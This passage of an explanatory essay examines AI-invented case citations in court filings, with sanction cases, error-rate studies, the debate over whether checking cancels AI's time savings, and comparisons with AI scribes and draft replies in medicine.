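Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about such filings. In June 2026 it had 1,600 examples from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. People who represented themselves account for 885 of the US entries. Many of them have no commercial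 database and don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, so their mistakes are easy to understand. The 587 entries involving lawyers are harder to explain, and their number has risen fast. Vaquill counted 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October.

These figures don't measure how often lawyers file invented citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions. Before a case can appear, somebody has to notice the error, a judge has to write about it, and Charlotin or one of his readers has to find the decision. Nobody knows how many invented citations drop out at each step, or how many briefs lawyers write with AI.

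Even the rise is hard to interpret. The list grew from 149 cases to 690 in about six months of 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that people had simply become better at identifying them, because better searching should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the list consists of court decisions. If a judge in 2023 failed to notice an invented citation, there is no decision about it to find later, so some of the growth could still come from judges and opponents looking harder.

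### A duty with no margin for error

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York held that Rule 11 requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on and confirm that they exist. The High Court in England said in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. At least one US state has since changed its court rules to require verification that cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited" (quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

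The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, makes the level of verification depend on the tool and the task. Lawyers can therefore use judgement about how closely to check an AI summary of a long contract, but they must always confirm that a cited case exists, because whoever signs a filing is responsible for it, whichever tool produced it.

A low error rate does not excuse an invented case. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. This did not persuade the court, and he had to pay $5,000 for the fake citations.

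A lawyer who cites an invented case is asking a judge to follow law that does not exist, even if the lawyer also cites fifty-nine real ones. The argument for tolerance, which weighs a tool's errors against those people make without it, therefore doesn't hold in law.

Even a fairly low error rate would leave errors in many briefs, because briefs cite so many cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight successive free versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents. The best version, from mid-2024, invented or mismatched 1.23% of its citations, and GPT-5.1 did so with 6.57%. If errors were independent, a brief with 60 citations would contain at least one error about half the time at the lower rate and 98% of the time at the higher one.

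The duty may be absolute, but courts don't always punish lawyers who breach it. Restrepo and colleagues point to *United States v. Cohen*, in which the court found no bad faith and imposed no sanctions. In their view, a lawyer who unknowingly files an invented case has failed in competence and diligence, and also breaches the separate duty of candour if he keeps defending it after being warned.

### Three rounds of AI review

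In June 2025, a lawyer for Affable Avenue, a company in a New York trademark case, filed a brief that cited 60 cases. Fourteen of them did not exist, according to the National Law Review (2026). Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes what happened next in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

Two days after the filing, another defendant's lawyer emailed him a list of the bad citations. He replied that he had given up a research subscription because of its cost and could not verify some of the cases. He had cross-checked with other tools, but now wrote that they "do not verify Westlaw citations". He also asked the other lawyer to check his corrected draft, but the other lawyer refused and told the court.

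Failla ordered him to explain himself. He compared his conduct favourably with that of the lawyers in *Mata* and quoted a criticism of them that he attributed to the judgment. The quoted words came from a law firm's web page about *Mata* and appear nowhere in the judgment itself. Failla reminded him that every lawyer must know how to verify a case without AI. Three weeks later, he submitted another brief citing a case that did not exist, although he had cited the correct case earlier in the lawsuit.

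At a hearing that August he said under oath that he had found cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself, although he admitted he could use research tools through a bar library. Failla concluded that he had acted in bad faith, because he knew his way of using AI was very likely to produce false citations. In February 2026 she entered default judgment against his client, Affable, because of his conduct. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported him.

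Suppose each of the three reviews had independently caught 80% of the invented cases. Even if all 60 cases had been invented at the start, fewer than one would have remained on average (60 × 0.2³ = 0.48). Since 14 remained, the reviews must have caught very little, repeated one another's mistakes or added errors of their own. A language model that does not look cases up can judge only whether a citation seems plausible, and invented citations do. The lawyer said that the error in his later brief was added during a "final verification" of his citations.

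### A firm with 440 lawyers

In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, invented case law reached an Illinois court even though several partners at the law firm had reviewed the brief. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that a partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to draft part of the brief after a trial. She knew that AI could hallucinate but said she had not understood that it could make up case law. She also knew that other partners would review her work before the firm filed it. Lead counsel told the court that he did not regard looking at the cases as part of his final review.

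The firm had once required its leadership and IT department to approve any use of AI in a brief. By the time of this brief, it asked only that anyone using AI review the output "meticulously". The drafter and several colleagues had published articles about the danger of using AI without verifying its output.

Lead counsel pointed out that only one of the 58 cited cases was false. The opposing lawyers then found fourteen places where a cited case did not support the brief's claim. In December 2025 the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and the drafter $10,000. It considered the lawyers' misconduct most serious after the first error came to light, when they had time to find and disclose the rest.

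A second reader helps catch invented citations only if she looks for them. If the drafter skips the check because partners will read the brief, and the partners skip it because they assume the drafter has done it, the brief may be less well checked than if one lawyer had worked alone.

Other courts have had the same problem. Judge Carl Barbier (2026), in *Gentry v. Thompson*, called four defence lawyers to answer for one brief with nine invented cases. In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock fined four lawyers $8,000 in total and warned that local counsel, who represent an out-of-town firm in the local court, risk "serving as a rubberstamp" for a brief.

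### A correction nobody read

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the court's order in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana. The plaintiff's lawyer had Claude write a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who discovered that some of the quotations were hallucinated. The lawyer pasted the errors back into Claude, asked for corrections and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

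The clerk did what defenders of professional checking expect. But to correct a false quotation, somebody has to open the decision and copy what the judge wrote, and the lawyer left that to the program that had made the error. A rewritten draft can also contain new hallucinations. The lawyers in *Mata* had made a similar mistake. When the court questioned their cases, they submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

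### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

The false citations in *Brooks* and many of those in *Jordan* referred to real decisions. Courts often treat such errors differently from invented cases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein distinguished between the two in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, where he fined a lawyer $2,500. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces the ruling.

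Gorenstein called a citation fabricated only if he could not find the case by name, or if the case was not at the location the lawyer gave and had nothing to do with her point. He did not count real cases cited with the wrong page number or name. He also did not count real cases on the right topic whose holding the brief "completely mischaracterized", though he called such citations grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions.

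This narrow definition makes sense if the aim is to prove misconduct. A lawyer can honestly misread a real decision, and two lawyers may disagree about what it held, but no lawyer can have read a case that does not exist. The lawyer in *Jimenez-Fogarty* described routinely checking every citation by hand against legal databases. Gorenstein could reject this as obviously false because any such check would have exposed the fakes at once. He could not have been so sure if the cases had been real but misdescribed.

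Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a misdescribed case is also harder to find, because checking it requires the text of the opinion and not just a lookup. An assistant who only confirms that all 60 cases in a brief exist will miss every misdescribed one. In *Jordan*, the opposing lawyers first reported one nonexistent case and found the fourteen unsupported claims only when they examined the other citations.

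Software has the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had several models with access to a legal database search for them. GPT-5 found 83% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 41% of what it flagged was a planted error, so a lawyer using it would have to rule out many false alarms. The planted errors were partly artificial.

The published breakdown of errors in US filings probably understates the share of misdescribed cases. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), the company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 documented errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations. These figures cover only the errors that someone noticed. If readers notice nearly every invented case they look up but only some of the misdescribed ones, misdescribed cases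 must make up more than 26% of the errors in filings.

### Ignorance, haste and trust

In the early cases, many lawyers told judges they had not known that a chatbot could make things up, or had taken it for a database like Westlaw. This was believable in 2023, but in May 2026 Edwards wrote in *Brooks* that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse".

Ignorance may still be part of the explanation. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and reports that in many of them the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong. The drafter in *Jordan* had heard the warning and even written about it, but did not apply it to case law. Someone can know that models hallucinate and still not suspect the paragraph she is reading. But ignorance can't explain a second false filing after a judge has pointed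 out the first.

Lack of time is another common explanation. In May 2026, a lawyer whose motion contained invented quotations told a California judge that he had used Claude to draft it because of "tight time constraints" (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*, 2026). Pfefferkorn's figures fit this explanation. In her sample, 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, and such firms have few people to spare for checking.

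But small firms dominate the American legal profession, so the 90% does not by itself show that their lawyers skip checks more often than others. Larger firms may also catch more errors before filing. Lack of time is one of the least damaging excuses a lawyer can give a judge, so we should expect to hear it even from lawyers who had time. It also better explains why a lawyer would use AI to write a brief than why he would not look up the cases afterwards.

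Misplaced trust in the tool seems to deserve more weight. It explains the AI reviews in *Flycatcher* and the corrections in *Brooks* that still contained errors, where the lawyers went back to AI after learning that its output was false. Restrepo and colleagues suggest that a long run of correct work makes this more dangerous, because a lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs accurate may stop checking before the first invented case appears. This is the automation bias that researchers have measured in doctors, though nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with lawyers.

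Lawyers trust a tool more easily when it has a respected legal brand. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company that owns Westlaw. The appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, only 117 name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model. Vaquill AI estimates that 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, and banning only ChatGPT would not have prevented those cases.

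Judges delegate too, although lawyers may also count on the court to catch what they miss. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi who issued a restraining order that cited a non-existent appeals decision and quoted legislation that was never enacted. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the judge said the draft should never have been docketed. In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from him. An Oklahoma state judge has admitted that an order he drafted with ChatGPT cited two cases that do not exist.

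### Have sanctions changed anything?

When the *Mata* case made the news in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) expected the publicity to "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, but he later called that hope naive. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges.

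Some penalties have become severe. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an appeals court that had to verify every citation in a brief itself. The court made the lawyers pay $15,000 each, more than $30,000 of their opponents' legal fees, and double costs. The largest sum in Charlotin's US entries involving lawyers is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers there had deleted the fake cases from a brief but left in the legal claims those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup.

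Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill AI found that only 158 of the 587 entries list a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 list a professional sanction. Some courts impose no penalty. In a bankruptcy dispute described in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, a dissenting judge complained of an "astonishing number" of wrong and even hallucinated citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care.

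Fines alone give lawyers little reason to spend an afternoon checking citations. LawDistrict's total for recorded monetary sanctions is just over $1.15 million, or about $1,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 US cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026. That is less than two hours' work at the $575 rate that Failla accepted in *Flycatcher*, and lawyers who are never caught pay nothing. Fines are not the main deterrent, though, since a public reprimand or a suspension can cost a lawyer far more in lost clients.

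Several lawyers have kept filing invented citations after being sanctioned or threatened with sanctions. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which fabricated citations kept appearing after a $10,000 penalty, a referral for discipline and an order restricting further filings. Even the brief opposing the next round of sanctions contained them, and that round ended in an award of $85,056. The lawyer in *Jimenez-Fogarty* filed a brief in another court with two fabricated citations two months after Gorenstein first ordered her to explain herself.

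These repeat offenders are unusual. Lawyers who started checking after their first fine don't appear in the records again. Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, accounting for 12 of the 114 cases. Most invented citations therefore come from lawyers who haven't been caught before, and sanctions can reduce those only if lawyers hear about other people's penalties and change their habits.

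Lawyers may be learning the wrong lesson from court penalties. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty than $2,500 if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Other courts have said much the same. This encourages prompt confession, which saves everyone time, but lawyers also learn that a good apology will make up for some of the failure to check. The fee award in *Flycatcher*, by contrast, pays opposing lawyers for finding invented cases, which should raise the chance of getting caught.

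Some signs now suggest that the growth has stopped. Charlotin's list gained about three cases a day between June and December 2025, then about five a day until mid-May 2026, and stayed at about that rate until October. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of that fall may disappear as late decisions are added to the records.

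If the fall is real, sanctions may be one cause. Lawyers may also be running citation checkers before they file, or judges may have tired of writing about the problem. Even if the number of cases held steady, the share of AI-assisted briefs that got a lawyer into trouble could have fallen a lot, because lawyers probably use AI for more briefs each year. If the number of those briefs doubled, the share would halve.

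## How does the burden of checking differ between medicine and law?

A lawyer can look up a cited case in about a minute. A doctor reading an AI scribe's draft may want to check whether the patient said the pain began on Tuesday or Thursday. If nobody kept the recording, she can rely only on her memory. Her check is then less reliable than the lawyer's, however long she spends on it.

| | Medicine | Law |
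|---|---|---|
| Does an authoritative record settle the question? | Yes for a standard drug dose, sometimes for a note, rarely for a diagnosis at the time | Yes for whether a case exists and what it says, no for whether an argument is sound |
| How long does a check take? | Under a minute for a dose, far longer for a summary of a thick chart | About a minute to look up a case, several more to read the relevant part, hours to test an argument |
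| How much time is there before use? | Often minutes | Usually days or weeks, sometimes hours |
| Who else checks? | A pharmacist may query a prescription, but often nobody rechecks a note | An opponent and a judge check court filings, but often nobody checks advice or contracts |
| Can the harm be reversed? | A record can, an injury often can't | Often, by a correction or an appeal, but not always |
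| Who bears it? | Mainly the patient | The client, the lawyer if a court imposes sanctions, and the opponent and court in wasted time |

Checking a summary against its source settles more in law than in medicine because legal sources are themselves the authority. A judgment establishes what the court held. A medical chart only describes a patient, and the description may be wrong, so a doctor can confirm that a summary matches the chart and still be misled about the patient.

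Lawyers also tend to have more time to check. A lawyer who works on a brief for a week can easily spend ten minutes on a doubtful citation, but the specialists in western China who tried a pre-visit chatbot spent less than five minutes with the average patient.

Unlike a clinical note, a legal brief has an opponent and a judge to check it, but they check only what reaches a court. A client who receives a letter of advice can't easily tell whether it is right, and many people now get legal advice from a chatbot without a lawyer. In most of the 153 Reddit accounts that *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyses, the writer mentions no checking.

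An early correction can undo much of the harm from a bad brief. But Affable Avenue lost its case by default because of its lawyer's conduct, and a defendant may spend months in prison before an appeal succeeds. An error in a medical note does no harm until someone acts on it, but after that it may be too late to help the patient.

### The burden varies by task

A doctor can check a scribe's note most easily straight after the consultation. If she signs twenty notes in the evening, she has to remember twenty conversations and may confuse two of them. She will notice an absurd sentence but may miss a plausible one that describes a different patient.

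Discharge summaries are hard to check because the chart that contains the evidence is long. MDedge's *AI in Medicine* quotes Wael Salloum, chief science officer of the clinical AI company Mendel, who has seen summaries state "no known drug allergies" for patients who had them. A single entry can disprove that statement, but a doctor has to search the whole chart to confirm it. Salloum says that constant verification "defeats the purpose" of summarizing.

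Sometimes the facts in a summary are right but the interpretation is wrong. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, noticed within a week that the tool he was testing recorded slightly raised prostate-specific antigen results as cancer progression, although small rises are part of normal variation. He caught this easily because he reviews all his notes after a visit, with or without AI. Checking the summary against the laboratory result alone would not have revealed the error, because the level had gone up.

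A doctor can quickly look up a drug's usual dose in a standard reference, though the right dose for a particular patient may also depend on weight, kidney function and other medicines. A diagnosis often can't be checked against a record at the time, so the doctor has to examine the patient, order tests or wait, just as she would without the model. The model's suggestion can still be valuable as a second opinion.

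Legal tasks vary just as much. Looking up a citation takes no legal judgement, but checking whether the case supports the point means working out which part of the opinion was necessary to the decision and whether a later court overruled it. The soundness of an argument is harder still to check, because no document contains the answer until the judge rules, and a higher court may then disagree.

University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes an experiment in which law students used AI to revise their memos. Students with weak drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse. The students had no authoritative text to check a suggested change in reasoning against, so they had to judge it themselves, as a doctor does with a suggested diagnosis.

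The burden of checking therefore varies more between tasks than between the two fields. Looking up a case is like looking up a dose, and judging an argument is like judging a diagnosis. A brief is easier to check than a clinical note mainly because dozens of its claims cite a published source, while much of a note records what only two people heard.

### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025), who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues that the need to check AI output cancels much of what lawyers gain from using it. A tool's net value is the time and money it saves minus the time and money spent checking its output by hand. Lawyers must check because models have no built-in connection to the facts, users can't see how models reach an answer, and lawyers have a strict duty not to mislead the court. More important outputs need more checking,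 so Yuvaraj concludes that the net value is often negligible.

A columnist in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes the milder claim that verification is a small burden for low-stakes tasks and a large one for core legal work.

Suppose a model drafts a brief with 60 citations and a lawyer needs 10 minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 10 hours. If the model saved her 15 hours of drafting, she gains five hours, but if it saved eight, she loses two.

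The result depends heavily on how long each citation takes to check. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* describes a hypothetical research task that would normally take ten hours, for which a model returns an answer with 25 citations. The article suggests that checking them could take eight hours, or about 19 minutes each. At that rate, checking the 60 citations would take about 19 hours.

However, this subtraction treats all the checking as extra work. A careful lawyer who writes a brief without AI also reads the cases, so the proper comparison is

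net saving = drafting time saved − (checking time − reading time without AI) − time to replace bad citations

Suppose again that the model saves eight hours of drafting and that checking takes ten. At the 6.57% error rate that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1, about four of the 60 citations would be bad, and replacing them would take four hours if each takes one. Whether the lawyer saves time then depends on whether she would have spent ten hours reading the cases anyway. If so, she gains four hours (8 − 0 − 4). If she would not have read them at all, she loses six (8 − 10 − 4).

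This is close to the main objection in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw. The critique argues that verification is part of a lawyer's job, since lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and partners' drafts. It adds that editing a decent first draft is faster than starting from a blank page, even with the checks. It also faults Yuvaraj for offering no studies of practitioners or time measurements, and for giving lawyers who never go to court only a paragraph in a 28-page paper. A firm can use AI for some parts of a file and not others, so a conclusion about legal research doesn't necessarily apply to the rest.

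The lack of measurements is a serious weakness in a claim about time. Yuvaraj seems to partly accept this, since the commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) calls the paradox a hypothesis. But the critique also claims that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on, which undermines its first objection. If that is true, proper checking is new work for them, and the relevant calculation is the one that ends in a loss of six hours.

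A lawyer with more than thirty years' experience replies in the comments that checking a model's citations is slower than checking ordinary ones, because someone can spend a long time searching for a case that doesn't exist. This is plausible because, although a failed search takes no longer than a successful one, the lawyer then has to rule out a misprinted page number or a misspelled name before concluding that the case is invented. The commenter also points out that the paper discusses AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis, although the critique says the paper's only example of a specialist legal product is one South African start-up.

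Yuvaraj's hypothesis that any increase in efficiency will bring a correspondingly greater burden of verification also goes further than the argument for it justifies. A model that drafts twice as fast doesn't put twice as many citations in the brief, so checking need not grow to match. It is much more plausible that checking takes up a large part of the time saved where errors have serious consequences and each one takes long to find.

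### How much time is left after checking?

The most direct evidence in law comes from experiments with students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, timed them, and graded the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, but it made the students much faster, saving slow and fast students roughly the same amount of time.

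A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two tools from 2024 on six tasks. Vincent AI is a legal research tool with retrieval, and OpenAI's o1-preview is a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Both improved the quality of the students' work and kept the gains in efficiency. AI World (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. If productivity means work of a given quality done per hour, the time needed fell by 28% to 58%.

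These results count against the idea that checking usually cancels the benefit, but they include only as much checking as the students chose to do. A lawyer who misses an invented case can lose her client's case, while a student only loses marks. According to AI World, work done with Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations as work without AI, so its users don't seem to have saved time by letting more errors through. Students using o1-preview did introduce new hallucinations, and they probably should have spent some of the time they saved on checking.

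Medicine has better data than law because electronic records log how long doctors spend on each task. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial in which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, but users of Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change.

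Nabla, an AI scribe, saved physicians little time per note. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that time per note fell by 41 seconds for Nabla users and 18 seconds for the control group, a difference of 23 seconds. But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the average covers all their notes and the whole saving came from those visits, Nabla saved about 80 seconds in each visit where it was used. A physician who spent another 90 seconds checking each draft would lose that saving. The checking might still be worthwhile, since users of both scribes reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

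Other studies find savings of a similar size.

- *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* estimates that emergency doctors spent 73 seconds less on documentation per patient with a scribe, or about 24 minutes over a shift with 20 patients. Nobody assigned the scribe at random, so doctors may have used it for simpler cases.
- A study across several sites, which *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites, found 13.4 fewer minutes in the record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and about one extra visit every two weeks.
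- In a randomized trial that Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarizes, documentation fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, with no loss of note quality.

Time savings vary somewhat around the averages. TechTarget reports savings of 25 minutes per eight scheduled hours among primary care clinicians who adopted a scribe. Savings can also be overstated without a comparison group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reviews a study of 3,442 physicians in which time per note fell by 0.5 minutes for scribe users and 0.3 minutes for colleagues without one, so only about 12 seconds of the fall can be attributed to the scribe.

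Writing notes is also only part of a doctor's day. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated consultations, documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the encounter, but the total encounter time, including reviewing and editing the draft, was not significantly shorter.

### Longer reading, faster writing

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, measured reading and writing time separately for 10,679 replies to patients by 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. With AI drafts, physicians spent 21.8% more time reading before they began a reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Their writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be due to chance.

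The study shows that a tool meant to save doctors time on messages saved little or none. Before the AI drafts arrived, physicians typically read for about 26 seconds and wrote for about 70. With the drafts, they read for roughly six seconds more and wrote for four fewer, so the total hardly changed. MDedge therefore overstates the result when it reports that AI increased the time doctors spent on messages.

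One example in the paper suggests why. A patient had written about elbow pain, and the draft mentioned a possible X-ray. The physician kept the first sentence and replaced the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been an injury. She couldn't have looked that up in the patient's record. She had to think about the elbow as she would have without the draft, and also read the draft.

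A Dutch hospital had a similar result. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed 919 replies by 100 clinicians. Those who kept a meaningful part of the AI draft wrote for a median of 74 seconds, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank reply, but they read for 53 seconds instead of 34. Total time was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without. Clinicians who opened the draft but discarded most of it took 171 seconds. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the three groups may have differed.

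HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024) summarizes an earlier pilot at Stanford in which clinicians used 20% of the drafts and their reading and writing times did not change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across studies, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Their replies were also longer, which patients may or may not want.

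So the paradox fits patient messages fairly well and scribes only in part, and it doesn't fit the student trials. A message is short, so there is little writing to save, and the doctor still does most of the thinking because she has to understand the patient's problem before she can approve an answer. But all these figures are net of the checking people actually did. If they checked too little, as the experiments on catch rates suggest they often do, the saving after an adequate check would be smaller.

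### Has checking survived better in medicine?

Cao (2026) argues in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* that people stop checking work when checking takes more effort than it is worth, and ranks several fields by how far this has gone. Clinical medicine ranks best, with checking "intact" because patients' safety is at stake. Law ranks second because sanctions deter people from skipping the check.

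The ranking uses a simple condition. Checking pays when

g × Δq ≥ c

where g is how reliably an inspection can tell good work from bad, on a scale from zero to one, Δq is the difference in value between the two, and c is the cost of inspecting one item. Cao's concern is telling work that reflects years of human learning from cheap imitations of it, but we can adapt the condition to errors. As an illustration, suppose a document has a 2% chance of containing an error that would do $10,000 of harm, and a check catches 80% of such errors. The check is then worth up to $160 (0.8 × 0.02 × $10,000).

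That figure is the check's value to everyone combined. The person checking spends all the time, but somebody else may suffer most of the harm. If a doctor would bear only a tenth of the harm, through a complaint or a lawsuit, the check is worth $16 to her personally. High stakes for the patient therefore don't guarantee a careful check. Professional conscience makes up for some of the gap, and in law, sanctions are meant to close it by making the lawyer pay.

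For medicine, Cao cites three kinds of AI documentation in which clinician review remains part of the workflow. These examples show that hospitals still ask for the check, but calling it "intact" should also mean that clinicians find the errors, and in studies they often miss them.

Cao writes that attorneys now check AI-generated briefs before filing, and cites a sanctions order and a court's requirement that lawyers certify their use of AI, both from 2023. Many lawyers surely do check, but the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *CFLP GenAI Fake Law and Fallout Report* (2025) draws on 520 cases from ten jurisdictions, up to September 2025, in which the court's record notes suspected or confirmed use or misuse of generative AI. Courts have continued to find invented citations since then.

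The order of the ranking is also doubtful. Failed checks in law become public because opponents look for them and judges write about them. When a doctor misses an invented symptom in a note, probably nobody finds out. Checking may look more reliable in medicine only because fewer people can see it fail.

Cao's worry about the future seems better founded. Senior professionals learned to spot errors by doing the routine work that AI now does. If fewer juniors do that work, fewer people will be able to check AI's output, and their time will cost more.

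Other high-stakes fields have the same problem. Deloitte, the consulting firm, had to give the Australian government a partial refund for a report with mistakes that AI had allegedly produced. Yuvaraj sees the episode as a preview of negligence claims against lawyers. A consultant's report has no opposing side with a reason to attack it, and clients usually pay for expert research so they don't have to do it themselves. A refund also can't undo a decision that a government has already based on a faulty report.

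Academic reviewers also miss errors that are quick to check. Cao cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had overlooked. Each reference would have taken a minute or two to look up, but reviewers are unpaid, have many papers to read, and judge the argument instead of the bibliography.

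### Designs that make checking cheaper

If writing comes to take almost no effort but checking still takes work, the best way to improve a tool may be to make its output easier to check. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, calls this imbalance the verification bottleneck and proposes, among other things, linking each claim to its evidence.

GANDR, the legal system that Qian and colleagues built, does this and adds an automatic audit. One copy of the model drafts the answer with a citation for each claim. A second copy is given the question, the passages and the draft, but not the reasoning behind the draft. It splits the draft into claims and labels each as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. The lawyer receives the answer and the list of labels.

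Two people with legal training judged 148 of these claims without seeing the system's labels. The audit found 88% of the claims that lacked full support, and 80% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, for every 100 such claims, it would flag 88, miss 12 and raise 22 false alarms. A lawyer could start with those 110 warnings, but she would still need to look at the other claims if one bad claim could lose her the case. The four labels agreed only weakly with the human judgements, so she should use them to decide where to look, not as final judgements.

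Such links can't confirm that a document omits something. The draft of one audited answer about a marketing contract cited a clause about sharing revenue to support the claim that the contract did not address who owned the intellectual property. The audit correctly flagged the mismatch, but no single clause could have supported the claim. A lawyer can confirm that a contract omits something only by reading all of it, just as a clinician can confirm "no known drug allergies" only by reading the whole patient record.

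In medicine, a scribe could link each sentence of a note to the moment in the recording when someone said it. The doctor could then listen to ten seconds of audio instead of relying on memory, provided the clinic keeps the recording. Software can also handle numbers without the model, as the Taiwanese handover tool does for vital signs. Neither design would help much with a diagnosis, since there is nothing to link to.

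Public defenders in New Jersey, who represent people too poor to pay for a lawyer, went further and gave up generated answers. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how experienced defenders first asked NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, 100 questions. NotebookLM had relevant briefs to work from, but 66% of its answers had problems. Some contained hallucinations or pointed to the wrong source, while others missed legal nuances, were incomplete or were padded with irrelevant material.

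The office instead chose a tool that searches 2,896 appeal briefs written by its own lawyers over 25 years, along with internal documents and public directives. A defender types a question and gets back paragraphs from these documents, with the title and filing date. A language model adds a short summary of each case to help her decide which briefs to open, but it writes no new arguments or citations.

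The search also makes mistakes. Of the paragraphs that defenders rated, they judged about a third irrelevant. But a defender can dismiss an irrelevant paragraph in a few seconds, while she might need an hour to disprove a false sentence in a fluent answer, or might not notice it at all. She also knows that a colleague wrote the retrieved paragraph for a real court.

The team also considered a search of all state and federal case law, which would have given defenders the precedents directly. It decided against this because the tool couldn't reliably identify which decisions were still good law. Higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, according to a study that Stammbach and colleagues cite. A reversed decision is a real case that says exactly what the brief claims, so a defender could confirm that it exists and check its wording without discovering the reversal. The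 office's internal documents include alerts about overturned cases, which saves each defender some of that work.

Even with retrieval, defenders still have to look for what is missing. On a public set of 170 defenders' questions, the best of eight standard search models placed only 37% of the relevant passages among its first five results. The models the team adapted to legal work did better, but a defender who reads five good passages still can't tell from them whether the search missed a stronger argument.

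## Can patients and other lay users tell a sound answer from a false one?

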